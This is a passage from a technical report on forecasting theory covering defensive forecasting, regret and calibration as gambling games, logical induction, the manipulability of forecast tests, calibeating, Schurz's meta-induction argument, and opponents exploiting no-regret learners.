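Let $S_t(p)$ be the number of bets the sceptic would buy at price $p$, with negative values meaning that he sells. Since $S_t$ is continuous, it is zero at some price, positive at every price, or negative at every price. If it is zero at some price, she announces that price and he makes no bet. If it is always positive, she announces 1, so his bets cannot pay more than they cost. If it is always negative, she announces 0, and he receives nothing for the bets he sells. The sceptic's capital therefore never rises, whoever picks the outcomes.

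Suppose two rounds have passed. A 1 followed a forecast of 0.3, and a 0 followed a forecast of 0.8. The sceptic suspects that low prices are too low and high prices too high. He takes each past miss, $y_i - p_i$, and gives it more weight if the earlier forecast was close to the new price:

$$S(p) = 0.7\,\bigl(1 - |p - 0.3|\bigr) - 0.8\,\bigl(1 - |p - 0.8|\bigr).$$

His gains in the third round would be as follows.

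| Price | His bet | Gain if 1 | Gain if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | buys 0.30 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | sells 0.45 | −0.09 | +0.36 |

The forecaster announces 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the new miss of +0.5 changes the sceptic's strategy and moves the price at which he will not bet to 0.75. If the outcome is 0, that price moves to about 0.13. In practice, a program finds the price by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

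Keeping this sceptic poor also keeps the forecasts smoothly calibrated. Consider the score

$$Q_T = \sum_{i=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^T (y_i - p_i)(y_j - p_j)\bigl(1 - |p_i - p_j|\bigr),$$

which is large when misses at similar forecasts go in the same direction. Round $t$ adds twice the sceptic's gain, which is never positive, plus $(y_t - p_t)^2$, which is at most 1. So $Q_T$ is at most $T$, and the smooth calibration error is at most a constant times its square root.

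Perdomo and Recht use the same method to get low regret. They change the sceptic's strategy so that he looks for gaps between the losses expected under the forecaster's probabilities and the losses that occurred. If there are no large gaps, acting on the forecasts does nearly as well as the best fixed action. For squared error the regret is at most $2\sqrt{2T}$, or 283 after 10,000 rounds. This is much weaker than the logarithmic bound for Laplace's rule, but the method covers many other losses and can give one forecaster both regret and calibration guarantees. It does not cover the loss of the umbrella carrier with a 50% threshold, because that loss jumps when the forecast is 50%.

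Vovk and colleagues tried a version of the method on 1,000 fair coin flips, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the coin flips, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, while Laplace's rule still gave the old flips full weight.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* extends the guarantee from two outcomes to any compact set of outcomes. Noarov and Roth (2026) use the method in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* to combine simple prediction rules. Their forecaster's squared error stays close to that of the best weighted sum of the rules, even against an adaptive adversary. If the rules also have a consistent edge over guessing, the forecaster has the stronger guarantee of methods designed for that case.

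### When the sceptic's strategy jumps

Now suppose the sceptic buys one bet at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price of 0.5 or more. Whatever price the forecaster announces, an adversary who sees it can choose an outcome that earns the sceptic at least 50 cents.

If she flips a fair coin between 0.49 and 0.50, and the adversary cannot see the result, the sceptic's gains are as follows.

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
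|---|---|---|
| Price 0.49, he buys | −0.49 | +0.51 |
| Price 0.50, he sells | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average | +0.005 | +0.005 |

The sceptic's average gain is now half a cent, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Hart had applied the minimax theorem to the whole game, but Vovk and Shafer apply it to one round at a time. They make the grid finer as the game goes on so that the sceptic's expected gains add up to almost nothing. V'yugin showed that this refinement is necessary.

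Their guarantee also accounts for luck in the forecaster's coin tosses. Vovk and Shafer describe a way to bet a dollar against the coin at fair odds so that the sceptic's capital never exceeds the coin bettor's by more than a tiny percentage. The sceptic can therefore grow rich only if the coin falls in a way that would also make the coin bettor rich. With a fair coin, the sceptic's chance of ever reaching \$100 is at most about 1%, even if an adaptive adversary is helping him.

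*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised method from the deterministic one by averaging the sceptic's strategy over nearby prices, which smooths out its jumps. It also shows that with two possible outcomes the forecaster never needs to choose between more than two forecasts.

A real sceptic may be unable to use a discontinuous betting strategy. Vovk and Shafer point out that no program can compute such a strategy exactly, because it would have to distinguish 0.5 from prices arbitrarily close to it. Against the Oakes–Dawid adversary, the deterministic forecasts of Vovk and colleagues approach 0.5, so an observer who reads prices to a fixed number of decimal places eventually cannot tell that the outcomes depend on them.

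### Regret and calibration as winnings

*Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) shows that regret and calibration error are the winnings of gamblers in the same imaginary game. A gambler may make any bet that the forecaster does not expect to lose according to her own forecast, so a forecaster who always knew the outcome would never lose money.

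One such bet pays the gambler the forecaster's loss minus the loss of some alternative forecast $c$. If she believes her own forecast, she expects it to do at least as well as $c$. For squared error the bet pays

$$(p_t - y_t)^2 - (c - y_t)^2 = 2(c - p_t)(y_t - p_t) - (c - p_t)^2.$$

The gambler buys $2(c - p_t)$ ordinary bets at the forecaster's price and pays a fee of $(c - p_t)^2$. His winnings equal the external regret if he picks the best single $c$ in hindsight, and the swap regret if he picks the best $c$ for each forecast value. If he instead buys or sells one ordinary bet per round with no fee, choosing the best direction for each forecast value, his winnings equal the calibration error.

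The ten-round learner in the opening example forecast 0.7 seven times and 0.3 three times. It would lose 0.50 to the first gambler, who uses $c = 0.6$. A gambler who could replace 0.7 with 4/7 and 0.3 with 2/3 would win 0.52. One who sold a bet at every 0.7 and bought one at every 0.3 would win 2.0.

A gambler who could also scale his bets would do equally well with regret bets or calibration bets. Dividing the regret bet by $2(c - p_t)$ leaves one ordinary bet with a fee of $(c - p_t)/2$, which he can make as small as he likes by moving $c$ towards $p_t$. Derr and Williamson conclude that the two kinds of bet are in principle equally good at exposing bad forecasts, but that the scores are not comparable because they limit the stakes differently and assume different knowledge.

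These gamblers choose their bets knowing the results, so they win something even from a perfect forecaster. If she forecasts 1/2 for 10,000 fair coin flips, the calibration gambler wins about 40 on average by betting on whichever side came up more often. The norms therefore forbid only winnings that grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Logical induction

An agent can be open to a Dutch book simply because it has not finished a calculation. Ordinary probability theory requires it to be as sure of every mathematical truth as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a bookie who has computed the digit can take its money without risk.

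Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the requirement by limiting the bookies. Their reasoner sets a price each day for shares in mathematical sentences, each worth a dollar if the sentence is true, while a slower process proves theorems one after another. The bookies are traders, which are strategies for buying and selling these shares. A program must be able to compute each strategy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that a different limit on computing time would also work.

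A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible profits have no limit. If the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit this by buying a share every day, since each share is worth a dollar once the theorem is proved. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose it is provable that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and together must be worth at least \$10. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

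Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all the traders into a single firm. They list the traders and scale down each one's trades so that it cannot lose more than a budget of $b$ dollars. The firm includes every trader $k$ with every budget $b$, at a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. It can therefore lose at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\sum_{b=1}^\infty 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$$

dollars, and if any trader can make unlimited profits, so can the firm.

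The reasoner then sets prices at which the firm earns almost nothing. Such prices can be described using a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The traders' strategies must be continuous in the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing. This is the defensive forecaster's rule applied to many sentences at once. The algorithm can only approximate such prices, but closely enough that the firm's profits stay bounded.

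Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to coherent probabilities. They also consider, for each day, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 50 cents. These sentences recreate the Oakes–Dawid adversary inside arithmetic. As the days go on, the price of each day's sentence on that day approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can profit from these sentences.

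The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. No computable function bounds how long a provable sentence might stay badly priced. While the price is wrong, a bookie may have a sure profit available, but he cannot repeat it without limit.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round an agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The traders are replaced by hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it.

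Oesterheld and colleagues require that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. They also require that if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total by which rewards in those tests fall short of the promised rewards grows without limit.

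Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.4 and the other gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, a different one each time, which the agent cannot predict. An agent that always takes the first option and expects 0.4 is not overestimating. But one hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In tests the digits average 0.5, which is more than the hypothesis promises, so the agent must raise its estimate to at least 0.49. To get that much reward and avoid overestimating, it must then take the digit in almost every round.

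Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a given reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. If the agent can always decline to bet, it therefore stops losing to Dutch books in the long run.

Their criterion also handles a case that is awkward for regret. One option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to choose the first option. Its regret, measured by what the second option "would have given", would be 1/2 per round, although choosing that option would have earned nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by defining rewards only for the options the agent chooses.

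The table compares the norms as bets.

| Norm | Who bets | What he knows | What he may risk | What the norm rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch book | A bookie | The update rule, and evidence when the learner gets it | Nothing | A sure loss of any size |
| Low regret | A gambler in hindsight | The best fixed choice | Stakes set by the loss function | Losses in proportion to $T$ |
| Calibration | A gambler in hindsight | How often a 1 followed each forecast | One bet per round | Losses in proportion to $T$ |
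| Defensive forecasting | A sceptic with a continuous strategy | Past rounds and the price | His starting capital | Any gain for the sceptic |
| Randomised forecasting | A sceptic with any bounded strategy | Past rounds and the price, while the adversary cannot see the coin | His starting capital | Unlimited gains, except with probability zero |
| Logical induction | Every polynomial-time trader | Prices so far | Any fixed sum | Unlimited gains |
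| Bounded inductive rationality | Hypotheses that promise rewards | Whatever they can compute | Their record in tests | Earning less on average than a guaranteed option |

### Can a bookie Dutch-book a calibrated forecaster?

A Foster–Vohra forecaster uses coin flips to choose her forecasts, so the Lewis–Teller theorem, which assumes a deterministic rule, does not settle whether a bookie can make a sure profit from her. He cannot if she announces only forecasts of the next outcome. Vovk and Shafer observe that the bookie gains nothing if the outcome is 0 whenever he buys and 1 whenever he sells. Such a sequence of outcomes exists for every betting plan, so no plan guarantees a profit, even if the bookie knows all the coin flips in advance.

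Like a deterministic learner, she is at risk when she prices the same event twice. Suppose she will flip a fair coin to choose between forecasting rain at 45% and at 55%. If she announces a credence of 60% before the flip, a bookie can sell her a bet for 60 cents and buy it back after the flip for at most 55. If she announces 50%, she is safe, like the meteorologist in the hurricane example.

Pettigrew shows that no Dutch strategy works if two conditions hold. The earlier credences must be a weighted average, with positive weights, of all the credences the updating rule might produce, and each set of later credences must assign probability 1 to the evidence behind it. His theorem is about updating rules in general, and its application to calibrated forecasters is this report's inference.

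The proof that the condition is sufficient is short. Let $c$ be the earlier credences and $c'$ the possible later ones, with weights $\lambda_{c'}$ that add up to one. Let $X$ be the forecaster's gain from the early bets and $Z_{c'}$ her gain from the later bets if she ends up with $c'$. She accepts only bets that she does not expect to lose, so

$$\sum_{c'} \lambda_{c'}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'}[X + Z_{c'}] = \mathbb{E}_c[X] + \sum_{c'} \lambda_{c'}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'}[Z_{c'}] \ge 0.$$

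If she lost money in every case, the left side would be negative. Each $c'$ assigns probability 1 to its evidence, so the average includes only cases that could occur together. So there must be some outcome and some result of the coin on which she doesn't lose.

The weights need not match the coin's true odds. If she announces 46% before the flip, she avoids a sure loss, but a bookie who buys at 46 cents and sells back after the flip makes four cents on average.

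A calibrated forecaster can satisfy the condition in every round by adopting a joint distribution over coin flips and outcomes. In this distribution, each coin has its true odds, and once a coin has selected a forecast, the outcome is 1 with that probability. If she derives all her longer-range credences from the distribution, she updates by conditionalizing on evidence that includes the coin flips. Her daily forecasts stay the same, so they keep their calibration guarantee. She can therefore be calibrated in expectation against every adaptive adversary and also immune to Dutch books.

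To do this, she has to treat her coin as evidence about the weather. Her distribution gives rain a 45% chance if the coin selects the lower forecast and a 55% chance if it selects the higher one, even though she may know the coin has nothing to do with rain. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* covers agents that assign no credence to their evidence, and requires only that their credences could be extended to include it. A forecaster who takes no bets on her coin is one of these agents.

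If she does take such bets and prices them as though the coin were irrelevant, she can be made to lose for certain. She will pay 50 cents for a bet on rain that is refunded unless the coin selects 45%. If the coin selects 45%, the bookie buys the bet back for 45 cents. With a side bet on the coin, as in the barometer example, he makes a sure profit of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 cents.

Even when no bookie is present, a forecaster can also expect randomising to make her do worse. Pettigrew proves that if an agent averages over the possible results of a randomised rule, she expects conditionalizing to guide her later choices at least as well as that rule. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 50% likely however a coin lands. If she uses the coin to choose between announcing 45% and 55%, her expected squared error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ higher than if she announces 50%.

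## Does meeting these norms give a reason to trust a forecaster?

A Foster–Vohra forecaster uses only its past forecasts and their outcomes. Without any other information about a city, it can forecast rain there and still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands its subject, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out. Passing most stricter tests is also weak evidence of understanding.

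### Passing tests without knowledge

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a tester called Alice and a self-proclaimed expert called Bob. In their simplest example, Alice rejects Bob if his average forecast differs noticeably from the average outcome after many rounds. Bob knows this. He says 50% in the first round, then 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the outcomes and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than one half, so after 1,000 rounds the averages differ by at most 0.0005. Bob passes, although he claimed certainty in every round after the first and an adversary could have made him wrong each time.

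Alice might look for patterns within the sequence. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of outcomes that repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. A constant forecast of 50% matches the frequencies in the odd and even rounds, but not in the rounds that follow two 0s, where the outcome is always 1. Even so, for any countable list of rules that pick out rounds in this way, some randomised forecaster matches the frequencies in the rounds that each rule picks out. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out.

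Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to tests of any form. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and anyone who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can randomise their forecasts so that they too have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

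The proof uses the same minimax step as Hart's proof of calibration. Because the test is required to be fair to real experts, a forecaster who knew nature's strategy would probably pass by announcing the probabilities it implies. By the minimax step, a single randomised forecaster can then do as well against every strategy without knowing which one nature is using.

Olszewski and Sandroni removed the deadline, so that Alice may reject Bob in any round and he passes if she never does. They still required that her decision not depend on what Bob would predict for later rounds. They applied this to hiring experts by considering a contract that pays Bob in advance and penalises him if he fails. Suppose the penalty is \$100 and the test wrongly rejects true experts 5% of the time. A true expert would accept any payment above \$5. But an ignorant Bob can keep his chance of rejection as close to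 5% as he likes on every sequence, so he would also accept any payment above \$5.

Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, went further by letting Alice wait for the whole infinite sequence before deciding. If Bob forecasts one round at a time, he can still pass any test that is a Borel function, which includes practically every test anyone could write down. The axiom of choice implies that there are tests he cannot pass, but gives no way to run them.

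Alice does better if Bob doesn't know which test she will use. Choosing the test at random doesn't help her if he knows the probabilities, because a random mixture of fair tests is also a fair test. If he doesn't know them, no single strategy protects him against every test she might choose.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, found an exception by requiring Bob to submit a complete theory, with a probability for every possible course of events, before any data arrive. Their test assigns each theory a set of sequences that has probability one under that theory but is meagre, the topological sense of "negligible" that Belot used. The theory passes if the actual sequence is in its set.

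Bob might still pass by choosing his theory at random. To stop him, Dekel and Feinberg use an uncountable collection of sequences that shares only countably many members with any meagre set. If the actual sequence comes from this collection, a theory passes only if it gave that sequence a positive probability. However Bob randomises, his theory has a positive chance of meeting this condition for only countably many sequences, so he is certain to fail on the rest of the collection. The condition doesn't make a true expert more likely to fail, because it rules out only sequences that have probability zero under her theory.

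The collection exists if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs another test that ignorant forecasters cannot manipulate, without needing that assumption.

These tests have little practical use. Foster and Vohra note that a version that rejects in finite time may take extremely long to catch an ignorant forecaster. Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge that if no single sequence has positive probability, as with a fair coin, the sequences on which they guarantee failure have total probability zero. But their result shows what information Alice was missing. Bob's record contains only the forecasts he made as events unfolded, whereas a theory also commits him to what he would have forecast had events gone differently. Someone with a copy of a forecasting program can find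 out what it would have predicted in those cases too.

Limits on computing power give Alice another advantage. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test that runs quickly but is hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass. The outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who does not give the correct factors a high probability. A forecaster who knows the process passes easily, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number, which is a hard computational problem.

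Alice can also compare forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe tests that identify which of two experts is informed, provided one of them is. If neither is informed, both can pass with false forecasts.

Calibration still works as a guarantee. The umbrella carrier's swap regret is at most twice the calibration error whether or not the forecaster knows any meteorology, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a form of calibration is equivalent to having no regret across a wide class of decisions. Someone who relies on such a guarantee needs to trust the algorithm and its proof, not the forecaster's insight. But the guarantee does not ensure that the forecasts will be informative.

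### Calibration and refinement

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two qualities using the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Take all the rounds in which a forecaster said $p$, and let $\bar y(p)$ be the fraction of them in which the outcome was 1. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t (p_t-y_t)^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \bigl(p_t-\bar y(p_t)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \bigl(y_t-\bar y(p_t)\bigr)^2}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

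The formula holds because, within each group of rounds, the deviations from the group's average sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel. The calibration score measures how far the announced numbers are from the frequencies, and the refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. A lower value is better for all three scores.

If it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, three forecasters score as follows over an even number of days.

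| Forecasts on odd and even days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. The third is miscalibrated but far more informative than the first, because anyone who has seen its record can read "75%" as "certain".

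The ten-round learner from the opening example has a Brier score of 0.290, made up of 0.052 for calibration and 0.238 for refinement. A constant forecast of 0.6 would have had a refinement score of 0.240, so the learner gained almost no information from the previous outcome. Over the ten rounds, the calibration score adds up to 0.52, which is the learner's swap regret under squared error.

Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. But one forecaster's Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because 0.25 is about the best possible for a fair coin and very poor for the alternating weather. Foster and Vohra make the same point about log loss, which is good for comparing two forecasters, but a tester can't use it to validate one of them without already knowing how predictable the process is. The refinement score alone is also easy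 to game, because a forecaster who never repeats a number puts every round in its own group and gets a perfect score of zero.

### Seidenfeld's case against calibration

In 1985, before the Foster–Vohra theorem, Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that calibration is a poor way to choose between sets of probabilities. One of his reasons comes from Dawid's theorem, which implies that every coherent forecaster who sees the outcomes is already sure she will be calibrated in the long run. Long-run calibration therefore gives her no reason to prefer someone else's opinions to her own. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) makes a similar complaint about an agent who sees a number's binary expansion digit by digit and tries to work out whether the number is rational. She is certain she will reach the truth, even though she would fail on infinitely many sequences.

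Seidenfeld argued that a calibration score rewards dishonesty in the short run. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 90% chance on Monday and, independently, a 10% chance on Tuesday. If she reports those probabilities, each forecast forms its own group and her expected calibration score is 0.09. If she says 50% on both days, she is perfectly calibrated whenever it rains on exactly one of them, which she thinks has an 82% chance, and her expected score falls to 0.045. Over 100 such days, half with a 90% chance of rain and half with a 10% chance, both expected scores are much smaller, but saying 50% every day still halves the score. Under the Brier score, saying 50% would raise her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.25.

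Seidenfeld also criticised using calibration surveys to correct people's later forecasts, because the survey questions may be connected. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of 100 statements that will all be true if one candidate wins an election and all be false otherwise. The person would appear severely underconfident or overconfident because of a single event.

These are strong reasons not to pay or rank forecasters by calibration. They matter less for a guarantee of calibration, because an algorithm built to be calibrated on every sequence has no private opinion to misreport. But someone who has an informed opinion would not want to discard it just to be calibrated.

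### Improving a forecaster without losing what it knows

Foster and Hart's solution is to correct the expert's forecasts after the expert makes them. Whenever the expert says 70%, their procedure replaces that number with the fraction of earlier 70% days on which it rained. If it rained on 40% of those days, the corrected forecast is 40%. The procedure uses the expert's numbers only to sort the days into groups.

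With hindsight, this correction would remove the expert's calibration score and leave only the refinement score. Foster and Hart prove that the corrector does almost as well without hindsight. Within a group of $n$ days, comparing each outcome with the average of the earlier ones instead of the final average adds at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ to the total squared error, which is at most $1+\ln n$. If the expert uses $k$ different forecasts, then on every sequence

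$$\text{corrector's Brier score} \;\le\; \text{expert's refinement score} + \frac{k\,(\ln T+1)}{T}.$$

With ten forecasts and 10,000 days, the last term is about 0.010. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the corrector beats the expert by roughly the expert's calibration score. The method works even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the expert's forecasts, and needs no randomness. In the alternating example, the corrector turns the third forecaster's 75% and 25% into 100% and 0% as soon as it has seen each forecast once.

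The corrector is deterministic, so an adversary can make the corrector's own forecasts badly calibrated. Foster and Hart therefore give a randomised version that calibeats the expert and is also calibrated. They extend both versions to several experts. *Proper Calibeating* examines whether such guarantees hold uniformly over all bounded proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if it makes honest forecasting optimal. Calibration carries over to all of these rules, but calibeating under the Brier score may not, so Foster and Hart give a method that guarantees calibeating under all of them.

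A related problem is to make an existing forecaster calibrated while barely increasing its error. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) study a learner that sees the original forecast in each round before announcing its own. The learner must bring its calibration error down to $\varepsilon$ per round while keeping its average squared error within $\varepsilon^2$ of the original forecaster's. They prove that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds are enough and that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can do it in fewer.

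For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds means 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 million for an algorithm from 2017 and 10,000 for one from 2024. Dagan and colleagues showed that calibration alone takes fewer than $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds when $\varepsilon$ is small, so also preserving the original forecaster's accuracy requires more rounds. Hu and colleagues also combine their method with Foster and Hart's corrector. If the original forecaster uses at most about $1/\varepsilon$ different numbers, roughly $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds are enough both to calibeat it to within $\varepsilon^2$ and to be calibrated to within $\varepsilon$. The combined forecaster is then informative if the original was, but the method itself adds no knowledge.

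### Can low regret justify induction?

Regret bounds also compare a learner with other forecasters, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used them to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past without already assuming that it will. Induction's past success can't justify it, because relying on that success is itself induction.

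In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, Schurz considers a "meta-inductivist", who sees the predictions of a pool of methods and combines them, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. The pool may include scientists, astrologers and supposed clairvoyants. Exponential weights is one way to set the weights, and its regret bound applies if the loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1. Schurz does not try to show that induction will succeed.

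The guarantee is a theorem that holds in every possible world, including one where the future is nothing like the past, so Schurz can use it without assuming that induction works. He then observes that scientific methods have predicted better than their rivals up to now. A meta-inductivist would therefore give scientific methods most of the weight today. Schurz concludes that we are justified in relying on them, because doing so follows from a strategy that is optimal among the methods available to us.

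The meta-inductivist's strategy can be optimal and still unreliable. If every method in the pool predicts very badly, the meta-inductivist will do about as badly as the best of them. The argument gives someone who has to predict a reason to use this strategy, but no reason to expect its predictions to be right.

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, thinks the argument comes close to succeeding but has important limits. It requires that something like a single scientific method exists and has a better record than its rivals. It also justifies relying on that method only for now, since a different method might have the best record later.

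His main challenge is that the theorem covers a fixed, finite pool of methods, but people keep inventing new ones, and a learner that is optimal relative to today's methods may not be optimal relative to later ones. The meta-inductivist also can't include every conceivable method from the start. For $T$ rounds of 0s and 1s there are $2^T$ possible sequences, and a pool with one method for each always contains a method that made no mistakes. The regret bound $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ is then about $1.18\,T$, which is useless because no learner can lose more than $T$.

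Restricting the pool to computer programs does not solve the problem either. If the meta-inductivist is a deterministic program, a second program can generate outcomes as the Oakes–Dawid adversary would against it, and a third can predict those outcomes perfectly.

Schurz replied in 2021 that people and machines can consult only finitely many methods at any time, and that the guarantee still holds if the pool grows more slowly than exponentially. A new method can be added by treating it as having agreed with the meta-inductivist in every earlier round, so that the meta-inductivist's regret against it starts at zero. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of methods. If one new method arrives in each of 10,000 rounds and the meta-inductivist sets its learning rate for a pool of that size, its regret against any method, counted from the round that method arrived, is at most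 429.

This answers the objection for pools that grow slowly, but it offers little protection against missing a good method that arrives late. If a perfect method appears with 400 rounds left, the meta-inductivist could lose in all of them without exceeding the bound.

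## Can an opponent who knows the learning rule exploit a no-regret learner?

So far the adversary has aimed only to make the learner fail, but many real opponents have other aims. A company that auctions advertising space to bidding programs, for example, wants revenue. If it knows how the programs learn, it can sometimes earn much more from them than from fully rational bidders, even though the programs have no regret.

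### What an opponent can always earn

Suppose a learner and an opponent play the same game $T$ times. In each round both choose an action, and each receives a payoff that depends on both actions. The opponent knows the learner's update rule and both players' payoffs, and can use this knowledge to plan its whole sequence of actions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much such an opponent can earn.

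Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value. This is the most the opponent can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, to which the learner plays a best response. Let $u_O(\alpha, b)$ be the opponent's average payoff when it plays the mix $\alpha$ and the learner plays $b$. Then

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b \,\in\, \mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b),$$

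where $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to $\alpha$.

An opponent can earn almost $V$ per round from any no-regret learner by playing the best mix in every round. Against a fixed mix, a learner with small regret must play a best response in nearly every round. If two responses tie, the opponent can shift its mix slightly to make the one it prefers better for the learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. A learning rule is manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more than $V$ per round by a margin that does not vanish as the game gets longer.

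### The Up/Down game

Hartline illustrates manipulation with the following game, which comes from Deng and colleagues. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Mid. If the opponent commits to playing Up with probability $q$, the learner's best response is Mid when $q$ is below 1/2, which gives the opponent −2; Right when $q$ is between 1/2 and about 0.91, which gives it $2 - 4q$; and Left when $q$ is higher, which gives it 0. None of these payoffs is above zero, and $q = 1/2$ gives zero if the learner plays Right, so $V = 0$.

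Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the opponent plays Up for 500 rounds, then Down for 500.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Final totals for Left, Mid, Right | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The opponent earns 0.9 per round. Replacing the learner's payoff of 0.1 with a smaller positive number would bring this closer to 1.

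The learner gains 50, loses it and then earns nothing, so it finishes with 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have given 0, so its external regret is zero. But in each of the last 450 rounds it would have earned 1 by playing Mid instead of Right, so its swap regret is 450. Mid had fallen so far behind in the early rounds, when the opponent played Up, that its total caught up only at the end of the game.

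This learner is an extreme case of a mean-based learner, a class that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than $\gamma T$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Exponential weights and common versions of EXP3 are mean-based.

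Exponential weights changes its probabilities gradually, which lowers the opponent's payoff whenever two totals are close. With the learning rate from the standard regret bound, the opponent earns about 0.68 per round in a game of 10,000 rounds and about 0.88 in a game of a million. The opponent can write down its whole plan before the first round, without seeing the learner's random draws or reacting to its play, and the same plan works against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough.

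### Why small swap regret prevents manipulation

Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can manipulate a learner with no swap regret. Hartline's version of the proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and let $\rho_b$ be the amount per round it would have gained in those rounds by switching to the best replacement for $b$.

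If $\rho_b$ is zero, $b$ was a best response to the opponent's mix of actions in those rounds. By the definition of $V$, the opponent then earned at most $V$ per round in them. If $\rho_b$ is positive, the opponent may have earned more, but only in proportion to $\rho_b$. The highest payoff it can get while $b$ stays within $\rho_b$ of a best response is the solution to a linear program, and for some constant $C$ that depends only on the game, this solution is never above $V + C\rho_b$. Averaging over the learner's actions gives

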